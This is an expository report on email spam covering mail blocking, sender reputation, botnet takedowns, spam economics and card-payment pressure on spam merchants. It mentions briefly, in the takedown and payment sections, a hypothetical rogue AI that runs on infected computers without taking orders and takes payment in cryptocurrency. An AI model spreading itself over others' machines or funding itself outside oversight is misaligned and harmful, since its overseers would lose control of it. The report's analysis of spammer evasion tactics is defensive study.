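Even correct settings don't guarantee delivery. In February 2026 Microsoft began delaying and refusing legitimate mail to Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live accounts. The rejected messages included invoices and the emails people need to log in to other services, according to Slashdot's *Emails To Outlook.com Rejected By Faulty Or Overzealous Blocking Rules*. One affected company told The Register that Microsoft's monitoring tool showed no problem with its address, and that it had never received a report through Microsoft's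 complaint-reporting scheme.

MXroute, a small email provider, logged the failure in *Delayed email to Microsoft* (2026). In 17 hours, Microsoft accepted 46,549 messages from MXroute's customers but delayed another 3,256, about 6.5 per cent of the total, so many times that MXroute handed them to a backup service. MXroute first blamed an error in Microsoft's system, and two days later accused Microsoft of trying to harm its competitors. After the problem ended, MXroute blamed a change to Microsoft's anti-spam system that took two days to fix, and said that large corporations had been affected too.

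Microsoft told PYMNTS that a temporary rate-limit issue "may be causing some messages to be incorrectly throttled" and that it affected only bulk-mail companies and mail sent through platforms other than Microsoft's own (*Microsoft Draws Internet Ire Over Wave of Email Blocking*). The second group includes independent servers. In May 2026, Tolenaar (2026), who sends notifications for a small community website, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Outlook.com had blocked his server for over a week. He said that the server passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and that he had asked several times for the block to be removed without receiving even a confirmation.

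Spamhaus has a better answer to such complaints, because it publishes a page for each listing on its main blocklist and explains how to get off it. It also separates listing decisions from commercial interests by giving Spamhaus Technology, the company that supplies its data to large customers, no say in who is listed. Spamhaus' *Beyond spam* argues that the organisation's independence lets it press for change solely for the good of the internet, but senders who dispute a listing still have to appeal to Spamhaus itself.

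Going to court is slow and uncertain. In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for putting it on a blocklist. Spamhaus denied that an American court had authority over a British organisation and stopped defending the case, so the court awarded e360 $11.7 million by default. An appeals court later threw out that sum. e360 then raised its claim above $100 million and later lowered it, but never proved its losses, and in 2011 the appeals court cut the award to three dollars.

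### Power in a few companies

Getting mail accepted is difficult, which is one reason to let a large company send and receive it. APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023) observes that people who find email hard to run pay somebody else to do it, and that many domains add a separate filtering company in front of their provider. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) found that by June 2021 Google handled mail for 28.5 per cent of popular domains and Microsoft for 10.8 per cent. Both shares had grown over the four years it examined.

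DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million domains, including less popular ones, and finds that about three quarters of email hosting lies outside Google and Microsoft, mostly with regional companies that bundle email with a website. But it counts each domain equally, whether the domain has one mailbox or a billion. Gmail alone has more than 2.5 billion users, so a sender who can't reach Gmail is cut off from much of the public.

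Nobody has measured how much of this concentration is due to spam defence. Convenience and price would favour large providers anyway, but sender reputation also helps them. Their servers already have a record, and they learn more about other senders from their users' reports than a small provider can. They can also set rules for everyone. Marcel Becker of Yahoo called the 2024 requirements "common sense", and most of them are, but no legislature debated them and senders cannot appeal to a regulator. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology attributes this to the weak law of 2003, which left spam to individuals and private companies.

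### How spammers get a good name

Spammers respond by buying new identities or stealing established ones. A newly registered domain has no bad record. To stay below Google's bulk threshold, a spammer can divide a campaign among many domains, a method known as snowshoe spam because it spreads the load. Each share of the campaign needs a separately registered domain, because Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together.

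A spammer who sends a million messages a day, at 4,000 from each domain, needs 250 domains. If a domain costs $10 and providers block it after one day, the domains add $2,500 to the cost of a million messages, 25 times what sending them cost in 1999. Graham estimates that a million messages bring in at most $750, so the campaign loses money. If each domain lasts ten days, the domain cost falls to $250 per million messages and the campaign makes a profit.

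The defence therefore depends on acting quickly against new domains. Spamhaus' *Available Zones* describes a list of domains first seen in the past 24 hours, which lets mail servers treat them with suspicion before anyone has complained. Google's rate limits also make it hard for a new domain to send 4,000 messages on its first day. A spammer can register domains early and let them age, but then pays for them before they earn anything. A botnet doesn't remove this expense, because it supplies free computers but not domains with good reputations.

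A spammer who steals a bookshop's email password can send mail through the shop's server, and that mail passes the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks because it comes from the shop's domain. The spammer can use the account until recipients complain or the shop reaches its sending limit, and then needs another one. According to Egressif, Spamhaus lists the IP addresses of bots that log in with stolen or guessed passwords, so that mail services can refuse the login before any spam goes out.

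Spammers also use large, reputable services, by opening accounts with them or by hiding a link behind a trusted redirecting service. Blocking the whole service would stop the spam but also harm its honest customers. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) notes that entire domains, including Hotmail, can be blocked because spammers use them. Spamhaus now gives abused legitimate domains and redirectors separate codes so that mail servers can treat them differently from domains that spammers own. Google tells services to immediately remove any client who sends spam, and it refuses their requests for guaranteed delivery. The larger the service, the more legitimate mail a provider would lose by blocking it, and the longer a spammer can hide among its customers.

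## What did botnet takedowns achieve, and for how long?

A takedown is a coordinated action that cuts a botnet off from its control servers or hosting. The largest takedowns between 2008 and 2012 reduced the world's spam by a third or more within days. In most cases the spam came back within weeks or months, because the operators rebuilt the botnet or their customers hired another botnet. The main exception is Rustock, which Microsoft and US marshals shut down in 2011.

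### How a spam botnet is organised

An infected computer, or bot, is useless to a spammer until it receives orders. These usually come from a control server, which *Master of Puppets* (Saito and Stringhini, 2015) describes as a central machine that issues commands and collects the bots' reports. One server can direct thousands of bots. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels take a nose dive as Rustock apparently taken down* (2011) put the Rustock botnet at 815,000 PCs and around 26 servers, or about 31,000 PCs per server.

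The servers are therefore the easiest part to attack, and operators prepare to lose them. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of networks that deliver malware, describes operators who spread their servers over several regions, rapidly change their IP addresses, or generate new domain names by formula. Each bot uses the formula to calculate a long list of names and tries them one after another. The operator can calculate the same list and regain control by registering just one of the names, so defenders have to block them all. Peer-to-peer botnets need no central server, because the bots pass commands to one another.

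### How defenders cut it off

Defenders can ask a criminal host's internet providers to disconnect it. They can also get a court order to seize the servers or take over the domain names that the bots look up. If they point those names at their own server, called a sinkhole, the bots report to the defenders and get no more spam to send. The sinkhole also records the bots' IP addresses, so that internet providers can warn the owners of infected computers. Police sometimes remove the malware remotely or arrest the operators.

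Most takedowns leave the computers infected. Shadowserver, a non-profit that reports infections to network owners, found that the number of infected addresses took about a month to halve for the Pushdo botnet, three months for Grum and nine for Cutwail. For Andromeda, a program that installs other malware, the number rose from 1.4 million after the takedown in December 2017 to 3.6 million in September 2019. Infected computers send no spam when nobody can command them, but a rogue AI takes no orders, so defenders would have to remove it from each computer. Spam offers limited guidance on removal because, as *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) points out, botnet research has mostly dealt with cutting off control servers.

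### McColo, 2008

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets. On 11 November 2008 its two internet providers disconnected it after the Washington Post showed them what it was hosting.

Reports of the fall in spam after the McColo shutdown ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reported about 60 per cent fewer delivery attempts, and Google's *2008* (2009) reported a drop of 70 per cent. According to Spamhaus, the low figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had refused most of it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) found that spam caught by blocklists fell by a larger proportion than total spam at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Much of the mail that disappeared would never have reached an inbox, so the takedown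 reduced the load on mail servers more than it reduced the spam that people saw.

McColo got back online through a new provider on 15 November, and its bots sent spam again for a few hours until that provider dropped it too. Within two weeks the Rustock and Asprox botnets had new control servers, according to eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*. Srizbi, which had once sent half of all spam, was defunct, and one expert told eWeek that spam wouldn't return to its old level without it. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that spam was back to that level by the second half of March, four months after the takedown. The German email security company eleven dated the recovery to early February (Dark Reading, *Eleven*, 2009).

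Spammers recovered faster from later disconnections of criminal hosts. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam rebounded in less than a month after the host 3FN went down and in two days after Real Host did.

### Rustock, 2011

On 16 March 2011, two US marshals, two computer forensics experts and a Microsoft lawyer arrived at a hosting company in Kansas City. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that a federal judge had authorised Microsoft to seize hard drives and reroute internet addresses in a single timed operation.

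The day after the Rustock takedown, Symantec's data showed 40.4 per cent less spam than a week earlier, and IBM saw a fall of 35 to 40 per cent (ITPro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown*). Symantec's MessageLabs service counted a drop from 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion. But Silicon UK reported, from the same MessageLabs data, that spam for March as a whole was only about 2 per cent lower, partly because other botnets had increased their output, with Bagle now sending the most.

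The reduction nevertheless lasted. The firm eleven measured 61.2 per cent less spam in February 2012 than a year before, about the same level as just after the takedown (Dark Reading's *Rustock Botnet* (2012)). Microsoft's count of PCs infected with Rustock also fell, from more than 1.6 million at the end of March 2011 to just over 700,000 in June (eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown*).

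### Grum, 2012

Security companies and volunteers took down the Grum botnet without the police, by persuading hosting companies to switch off its control servers (Krebs on Security, 2012). When a server in Panama went down, the operators set up replacements in Ukraine. These lasted a day before the hosts shut them down on 18 July, along with the last server, in Russia.

According to eWeek, the security company FireEye counted 120,000 machines sending Grum's spam before the takedown and none after it, and estimated that spam fell by about 50 per cent worldwide. The takedown can't have caused the whole fall, because FireEye estimated that Grum sent only 18 per cent of spam. Another botnet, Lethic, had gone quiet at the same time.

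Grum's bots couldn't contact a new server once the master server was shut down, so its operators would have had to infect hundreds of thousands of new machines to rebuild the botnet (Microsoft's *Researchers knock out the grum botnet*). They tried to set up new control servers anyway, but a rival botnet, Festi, grew instead (Spamhaus' *Spam botnets*).

### Necurs and Emotet

Necurs did have several domain-generating formulas as a fallback. Researchers worked them out and calculated the 6.1 million names that the bots could look up over the next 25 months. In March 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order covering five registries, the organisations that administer domain endings such as .com. Shadowserver persuaded another 22 registries abroad to act voluntarily. The registries blocked the unused names, and the defenders needed to register only about a thousand a year for their sinkholes.

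After the Necurs takedown, about 155,000 infected addresses a day contacted the sinkholes at first. Shadowserver doesn't report how much spam the takedown prevented. One infected machine had sent 3.8 million messages in 58 days (NetSec.news' *Microsoft Announces Takedown of Necurs Botnet*), but Necurs had been shrinking since 2017. The takedown is a clear case of suppression, because the defenders have to keep renewing their domains while infected machines remain, and their list of domain names covered only 25 months.

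The action against Emotet went further. Emotet had infected over 1.5 million computers and delivered other malware to them. On 27 January 2021 Europol and authorities in eight countries announced that they had taken over its control servers, and they used the servers to send the infected computers an update that would remove the malware (Arete's *Good Europol Hunting*). But Emotet returned nine and a half months later, in mid-November, when TrickBot, a partner botnet that had survived its own takedown in October 2020, installed a new version on machines it already controlled (Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues). According to Cisco Talos, the new Emotet at first sent less spam than the old one had at full strength.

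### Operation Endgame and Sality

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have attacked several malware networks at a time in a series of actions called Operation Endgame. Most of these networks exist mainly to install other malware or steal passwords rather than to send advertising spam, so the police measure their results in servers rather than messages.

| Date | Main targets | Reported result |
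|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | over 100 servers, over 2,000 domains, four arrests |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, Hijackloader, DanaBot, Trickbot, Warmcookie | about 300 servers, 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | over 1,025 servers |
| June 2026 | Amadey, StealC, SocGholish | over 300 servers, 27 million stolen credentials recovered |

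The figures come from Fortune (2024), Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (2025), Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* and Witts's *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* (2026). Bumblebee and Trickbot appear in both of the first two rows, which are a year apart. Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* says the 2025 action was aimed at variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first. Amadey and StealC presented a different difficulty because their customers ran their own servers, and the security company ESET found 53 separate groups of them for Amadey and 73 for StealC (CyberInsider).

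On 31 August 2026, US authorities led an action against Sality, a 23-year-old peer-to-peer botnet whose uses included spam. At its peak, it had up to a million machines. The defenders redirected the bots to sinkholes, so the operator could no longer command them (The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026)). It is too early to judge the result, since McColo's spammers took about four months to recover.

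### Twelve takedowns compared

Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, compared 12 takedowns using ten years of data from a spam trap, an internet domain that has never had legitimate users. They estimated how each takedown changed the number of addresses sending spam to the domain, as a share of internet providers' customers. Half of the takedowns reduced this share in the first week, but only three had reduced it after six weeks. The table shows those three and three that rebounded.

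| Takedown | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | host disconnected | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Waledac, 2010 | domains withdrawn | not significant | −3.5% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | servers seized, arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, 2011 | servers seized | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Grum, 2012 | servers switched off | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, 2013 | communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

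The increase after McColo seems to conflict with companies' measurements of spam volume. In December 2008 the security firm Marshal8e6 still measured only about 40 per cent as much spam as in September (eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*). Both findings can be true if spammers had infected more machines and each one sent less. Spamhaus had predicted that the gangs would have to infect many more computers, and Google later suspected them of building sturdier botnets that sent less spam. But Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that a single spam trap may also have picked up an unrepresentative sample of spammers.

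### Why Rustock stayed down

The method of attack explains why Rustock recovered in 2008 but not in 2011 better than central control does, because the botnet depended on central servers both times. In 2008 McColo lost its connection but kept its servers, and a few hours back online were enough for the bots to start sending again. In 2011 the marshals took the drives while Microsoft rerouted the addresses, so the operators had no time to move. Bredolab, the other takedown with a large lasting effect, also involved a physical seizure. Edwards and colleagues noticed this too but cautioned that the seizures may not have caused the lasting effects.

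Arrests were not essential to ending a botnet. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) credits legal and technical measures for Rustock's end. An arrest may have helped against Mega-D, which survived the McColo takedown and a second one in 2009 but was presumed dead after the FBI arrested its alleged operator in December 2010 (eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns*). However, the spam trap recorded more spam-sending machines after arrests in 2012 connected with the Hermes and Carberp botnets.

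None of this explains why rivals didn't permanently replace Rustock's spam, as they had replaced Srizbi's. Edwards and colleagues found that the number of spam-sending machines began to decline steadily in December 2010, three months before the seizure. They suggest that better filters had forced spammers to use more expensive methods, and they link a further decline from June 2012 to pressure on card payments. They conclude that spam fell overall probably mainly because of measures other than takedowns. The seizure probably ended Rustock, but total spam stayed low because sending it had become less profitable for all spammers.

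### How much a temporary drop is worth

Suppose, as an illustration, that a takedown cuts spam by 60 per cent and the effect fades evenly to nothing over four months. The average reduction over those months is 30 per cent. Four months are a third of a year, so the year's volume falls by 10 per cent. In general, if each effect fades before the next takedown,

reduction over the year = takedowns per year × (initial drop ÷ 2) × (recovery time in months ÷ 12)

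The table keeps the initial drop at 60 per cent and changes the recovery time and the number of takedowns.

| Recovery time | One takedown a year | Three a year | Takedowns needed for a 30% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| 1 month | 2.5% | 7.5% | 12 |
| 2 days | 0.16% | 0.5% | about 180 |

The recovery times roughly match those Google reported for McColo, 3FN and Real Host, although the two later hosts were probably responsible for less spam than McColo. If recovery takes two days, defenders would need a takedown every other day to have the same effect as three a year when recovery takes four months.

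If defenders always wait for spam to recover fully before acting again, they can't reduce the year's volume by more than half the initial drop, which is 30 per cent in this case. To do better, they have to act during the recovery or find targets that don't recover. A 60 per cent drop that lasted all year, as eleven's figures suggest Rustock's did, would prevent as much spam as six takedowns like McColo's.

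### Are takedowns futile?

Defenders attacked the Lethic, Waledac, Mariposa and Zeus botnets in a single quarter, but spam held steady or rose (Landesman, *Are takedowns an exercise in futility?*, 2010). An internet provider that served some of Zeus's control servers repeatedly lost its connection, and at least once found a new one within 24 hours. Google wrote of the same quarter that spammers "simply buy, rent, or deploy another" botnet when they lose one. Takedowns of services that rent out attacks on websites had a similarly brief effect, lasting at most about six weeks according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025).

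Landesman still supported takedowns because they can make crime more expensive. Each move costs a criminal host money and perhaps honest customers, and each court order sets a precedent for the next. Microsoft used the courts against Waledac in 2010, Rustock in 2011 and Necurs in 2020. Google suspected that spammers ran their botnets below capacity after McColo was shut down, to avoid exposing another host, which would also have been a cost. Edwards and colleagues counted infected machines, not spammers' expenses, so their results don't show whether the cost was large.

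But defenders also have to work harder. *Marked for Disruption* warns that operators who escape prosecution may come back with a more resilient botnet. Defenders took down Grum, which had no fallback, in a few weeks, but Microsoft's action against Necurs followed eight years of work (SecurityWeek's *Necurs Botnet Takedown*), and Europol had been working against Sality since 2017.

Takedowns can also produce or destroy intelligence. Police used a database seized from the operator of Smokeloader to find his customers, and detained some of them (ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in 'Operation Endgame' follow-up sting*). But Spamhaus assumed that the McColo shutdown had sidelined police investigations of the criminals there, and some researchers complained that Microsoft's action against Zeus had spoiled their work.

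A takedown helps most when defenders use the time it gains to clean infected machines. By June 2011, anyone who regained control of Rustock would have had fewer than half its bots. But a takedown can't stop spammers from hiring a different botnet, and they will keep doing so as long as enough people buy and someone processes the payments.

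## What happened when spammers lost access to card payments?

Most spam that advertises goods earns money only if customers can pay by card. From 2011, brand owners and the card network Visa put pressure on the few banks that accepted such payments, and the banks closed many sellers' accounts. The online trade in counterfeit software collapsed. Online pharmacies lost sales, but most of them found another bank. The pressure did not affect spam that spreads malware or tricks people into sending money directly.

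### How the spam business divides the work

Since about 2005, most spammers have worked as affiliates, independent advertisers who earn a commission on the sales they bring in. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) put the commission at 30 to 50 per cent of each sale. Affiliates can send spam from their own botnet or hire someone else's. An affiliate programme supplies the websites, takes the card payments, finds suppliers to ship the goods and answers customers' questions.

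Levchenko and colleagues traced one order from start to finish. On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet sent a Viagra advertisement that linked to a shop called Pharmacy Express, which belonged to a programme in Russia. The shop's domain name came from a Russian registrar, its name server was in China and its web server was in Brazil. The payment page ran on a computer in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. Ten days later the goods arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

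### From 350 million messages to 28 orders

A spammer's income depends on how many recipients buy, which nobody had measured well before 2008. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured it in *Spamalytics* (2008) by rerouting some of the spam that the Storm botnet was already sending.

Some of Storm's infected computers, called workers, sent the spam. Others, called proxies, accepted connections from outside and relayed instructions to the workers from a few master servers. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies, and changed the instructions that passed through them. Workers still sent the same advertisements to the same people, but the links now led to the researchers' copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Visitors could browse and fill a shopping basket. If they clicked "Checkout", they got an error message, and the researchers recorded an order without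 collecting any card details. The experiment produced no extra spam, because the workers would otherwise have got their instructions from another proxy.

The table shows the results for the pharmacy campaign over 26 days in March and April 2008. It leaves out visits that the researchers attributed to security companies' software.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
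| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

Kanich and colleagues couldn't tell how many messages reached an inbox, but had Storm send the same spam to test accounts. Gmail let about 68 of every million messages into the inbox, Yahoo about 17 and Hotmail none. If every recipient had been behind Gmail's filter, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, hardly enough to produce 10,522 visits. Most visitors presumably used mail services with weaker filters. The researchers found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective defence.

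The campaign got one order for every 12.4 million messages. Graham had allowed for up to 15 orders per million, nearly 200 times that rate. All but one of the 28 orders were for male-enhancement products, and the orders totaled $2,731.88.

### What a million messages earn

An affiliate's profit on a million messages is

profit = orders × average price × commission × share of orders paid − cost of sending

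Storm's campaign brought in 0.0806 orders per million messages at an average of $97.57, or $7.86 in sales. If the affiliate keeps half and every customer's payment goes through, the income is

0.0806 × $97.57 × 0.5 × 1 = $3.93

*All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* quotes Rao and Reiley, who put the market price of sending spam at $20 to $50 per million messages. An affiliate who hired a botnet at that price would have lost between $16 and $46 per million messages, and would have needed about 5 to 13 times as many orders to break even. In 2008 Kanich and colleagues had seen a price of just under $80 per million, and calculated that hiring a botnet would have made sense only if it were 20 times cheaper.

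Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues think its operators were probably advertising for themselves, so they didn't pay the market price. The pharmacy campaign went to almost the same mix of mail domains as the messages Storm used to infect new computers, which only the operators had a reason to send. Both campaigns also used addresses that Storm had copied from infected machines. Storm's other, smaller campaigns showed neither pattern, so the operators may have sent those for paying customers.

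The experiment covered only about 1.5 per cent of Storm. Across the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year, of which the operators might have kept half. The researchers guessed that running the botnet cost about as much as two or three good programmers. That would be a decent business for a small team, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM employee had claimed.

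The calculation is based on one botnet and 28 orders, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rate elsewhere. But chance can't explain the gap. A count of 28 is statistically compatible with a true average of up to about 40, which would raise the affiliate's income to $5.70 per million emails. Adding repeat orders, which can make up 30 per cent of a pharmacy's sales, would bring it to about $8, still well short of $20.

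The worldwide estimate in Rao and Reiley's 2012 article is similar. They put the gross revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise at about $200 million a year, or about $5.50 per million messages at 100 billion messages a day. Their estimate isn't an independent check, because they relied on studies of infiltrated botnets.

The gap implies that hiring a botnet made sense only for unusually successful campaigns or for something more lucrative than pills. Income per message was so low that a small extra cost could also make a campaign unprofitable. Suppose a spammer spreads a million messages a day over 250 domains and replaces the domains every ten days. Even at $1 each, the domains cost $25 per million messages, three times the sales from a million Storm messages.

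Spam filters reduce the number of orders a spammer gets, while sender reputation and takedowns raise the cost of sending. But if customers' payments don't go through, the spammer earns nothing, even when a botnet makes sending free. Rao and Reiley therefore recommended legal action against payment processing.

### Three banks for 95 per cent of the goods

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, and their software visited websites that accounted for 98 per cent of them. They identified 45 affiliate programmes and individual shops selling drugs, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. They tried to place 120 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. The customer's bank approved 76 of the payments, and 56 went through completely. Of those 56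 orders, 49 arrived.

The card issuer told the researchers which bank had collected each payment. Only 13 banks were involved. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the spam advertising these goods. The researchers hadn't ordered from every website, so this figure assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank. Their test orders supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

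A chokepoint is a resource that an operation needs, that few suppliers provide, and that is slow or expensive to replace. The table compares three resources that shops advertised by spam needed.

| Resource | Largest suppliers' share | Alternatives | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | one registrar, almost 40% | about 900 registrars | often under $1 |
| Web server | one host, over 10% | thousands of hosts, millions of hijacked computers | on demand, from $30 a month |
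| Bank that collects card payments | three banks, over 95% | few banks willing to take the risk | days or weeks, and high fees |

Registrars and web hosts were concentrated too, but a shop that lost its domain name or server could quickly get another. Suppliers of the goods were also easy to find. Replacing a bank took longer because the new bank had to examine the seller, and the card network and often a payment company had to be involved. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find even a middleman who would open an account in less than five days.

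Banks are cautious because a seller's bank has to cover refunds if the seller disappears. The customer's bank pays the seller's bank through a network such as Visa or MasterCard, and the customer can dispute the payment months later. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), an ordinary shop might pay under 2 per cent of its sales in processing fees, while a risky seller might pay 10 per cent or more. Banks also commonly hold back 10 per cent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day hold, a programme that takes $1 million a month can have $600,000 held by the bank, and it may lose all of that if the bank closes its account.

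Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programmes still used the same banks, and nearly all of those that had switched had moved to another bank on the original list. The only new bank was also in Azerbaijan.

The researchers proposed that American banks refuse card payments to a list of banks that handled spammers' sales. A few test purchases would keep the list up to date, and defenders could add a bank faster than a programme could find a new one. Pressing the foreign banks directly seemed less promising, because the sales weren't clearly illegal in those banks' countries. American banks already refused some payments for online gambling, but the researchers expected strong political resistance to their proposal.

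### How complaints closed the accounts

Brand owners used the card networks' own rules instead. In late 2010 they reached an agreement with payment companies and the White House official responsible for intellectual property to speed up action against sellers of counterfeits. A complaint then worked as follows:

1. The brand owner orders its own product from a suspect website.
2. It sends the evidence to the card network, which identifies the seller's bank.
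3. The network tells the bank to act, and can fine it or stop it from handling cards.
4. The bank closes the seller's account and may keep the money it has held back.

In June 2011 Visa strengthened this threat by classing online pharmacies as high-risk, raising its fines and explicitly listing the sale of counterfeit goods among illegal transactions. Banks now needed $100 million in equity capital to take on new high-risk online sellers.

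McCoy and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes over two years. They tried to place 676 orders, 429 of which succeeded, and obtained data on about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account complained about disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened after a programme stopped using an account, depending on whether anyone had complained about it.

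| Goods | Complaint | Accounts | Stayed with the same bank | Moved to another bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | no | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Drugs | yes | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software | no | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software | yes | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly made it harder for programmes to stay with the same bank, but for pharmacies they didn't increase the share of cases in which sales appeared to stop. A programme forced to move still lost sales while it looked for a new bank, and it often forfeited more than $1 million in retained revenue. A complaint cost the brand owner little more than a test purchase of a few tens of dollars and the staff time to follow it up.

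Software sellers did worse because their main opponent, a large software company, was more thorough. In November 2011 the company began complaining about every programme that sold counterfeit software, and when a programme found a new bank, the company complained about that account too. One programme, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed.

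Two things make the size of the effect uncertain. A Latvian bank used by software sellers ran into a banking crisis at almost the same time, so not every lost account can be attributed to the complaints. Some sellers had also learned to recognise the researchers' orders, so a refused order didn't always mean that the seller had no bank.

Pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and nobody pursued them as systematically, but they were still worried. In March 2012 one affiliate complained of declined and cancelled orders at most programmes and wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

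### How the programmes adapted

Every complaint began with a test purchase, so programmes tried to stop investigators from buying. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders. Others asked for a driving licence or a scan of a prescription, or rejected cards from the issuers that investigators used. One stopped offering Visa to Americans but still offered it to visitors with European IP addresses. McCoy and colleagues had to obtain cards from several issuers to continue their study.

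Checks strict enough to stop investigators now drove away the programmes' customers too, just as a strict spam filter also blocks legitimate mail. After one programme began asking new customers for photo identification, an affiliate reported that only about 10 per cent of his orders went through. At that rate, an affiliate's income from a million of Storm's messages would fall from $3.93 to 39 cents. Some programmes avoided the checks by selling only to existing customers, but they then lost the new business that spam was supposed to bring in.

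Programmes also exploited the rule that only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits. Two programmes that sold pirated software removed the complaining company's products and kept their banks, while continuing to sell other companies' software. Pharmacies began to replace Viagra with sildenafil citrate, the same drug under its generic name, although many customers may not have recognised that name.

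Other sellers disguised what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 nearly 90 per cent of the pharmacy payments had the right one. After Visa named the pharmacy codes as high-risk, sellers increasingly posed as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study close to 70 per cent of the codes were wrong. One programme that sold software took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. A false code breaks the card networks' rules, so a bank can close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

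Programmes that lost their card accounts tried Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. By all accounts, software sellers' attempts to use PayPal and Bitcoin failed. Cards had brought in over 95 per cent of one large online pharmacy's revenue. Most shoppers had little reason to learn an unfamiliar way to pay when another website still took Visa.

The programmes also kept finding banks in new countries. Two of the three banks from 2010 had lost most of this business by early 2011, before the brand owners' campaign began. The Latvian bank's parent company said it had dropped a customer who was involved in spam. Pharmacies moved to banks in Mauritius and Georgia, and later to China. Willing banks remained scarce, but the list of them changed too often for a single round of closures to have a lasting effect.

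McCoy and colleagues measured orders and accounts, not spam. The complaints began about seven months before the decline in spam-sending machines that Edwards and colleagues found from June 2012. That timing is consistent with the complaints having reduced spam, but other causes could have contributed.

### What pressure on card payments can't reach

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) said that some reports in May 2011 had exaggerated by suggesting that closing the three banks would end spam. It pointed out that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and that a significant part of spam didn't directly sell anything. The figure of 95 per cent applies only to the three kinds of goods, and links to those goods made up 38 per cent of the links that Levchenko and colleagues collected.

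The Storm experiment shows that spam can succeed much more often when it doesn't have to make a sale. Kanich and colleagues also rerouted messages that invited people to download a supposed electronic postcard, and replaced the usual malware with a harmless program. In the first of two such campaigns, one person ran the program for every 265,000 messages, a success rate about 47 times that of the pharmacy advertisements. Each success would normally have given the operators a new bot, with no need for a bank, a supplier or a paying customer.

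Fraud also avoids the chokepoint. In business email compromise, the victim typically sends the money by bank transfer, so there is no merchant account for Visa to close. There is also no product, and no brand owner with a reason to make a test purchase. Cryptocurrency removes the need for a bank that takes cards, and a rogue AI could be paid that way too. It worked badly for software sellers because their customers could shop elsewhere, but a fraudster can insist on it because a victim who believes the story can't turn to another seller.

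## What does the present settlement cost, and is it stable?

The nuisance of spam has settled at a level most people tolerate. Its volume has risen only slowly since 2017, and filters keep most of it out of sight. The best-known estimate of its cost, from 2012, is about $20 billion a year, roughly a hundred times what spammers and their merchants took in. But Americans' reported losses from online crime, some of which begins with an email, grew about twentyfold between 2015 and 2025.

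### How much spam is sent

The usual figure for today's spam is 160 billion messages a day, against about 100 billion around 2010. The 160 billion is calculated rather than counted. According to Ora's *How much spam email is sent daily?*, it is 46 per cent of an estimated 347 billion emails a day in 2023. AntiSpamEngine's *Spam Statistics* credits it to EmailTooltester, a website that reviews email software. Ellis and Brandl's *How many spam emails are sent per day in 2026*, on that site, now gives 195 billion a day for 2025, which is 51.8 per cent of 376.4 billion emails.

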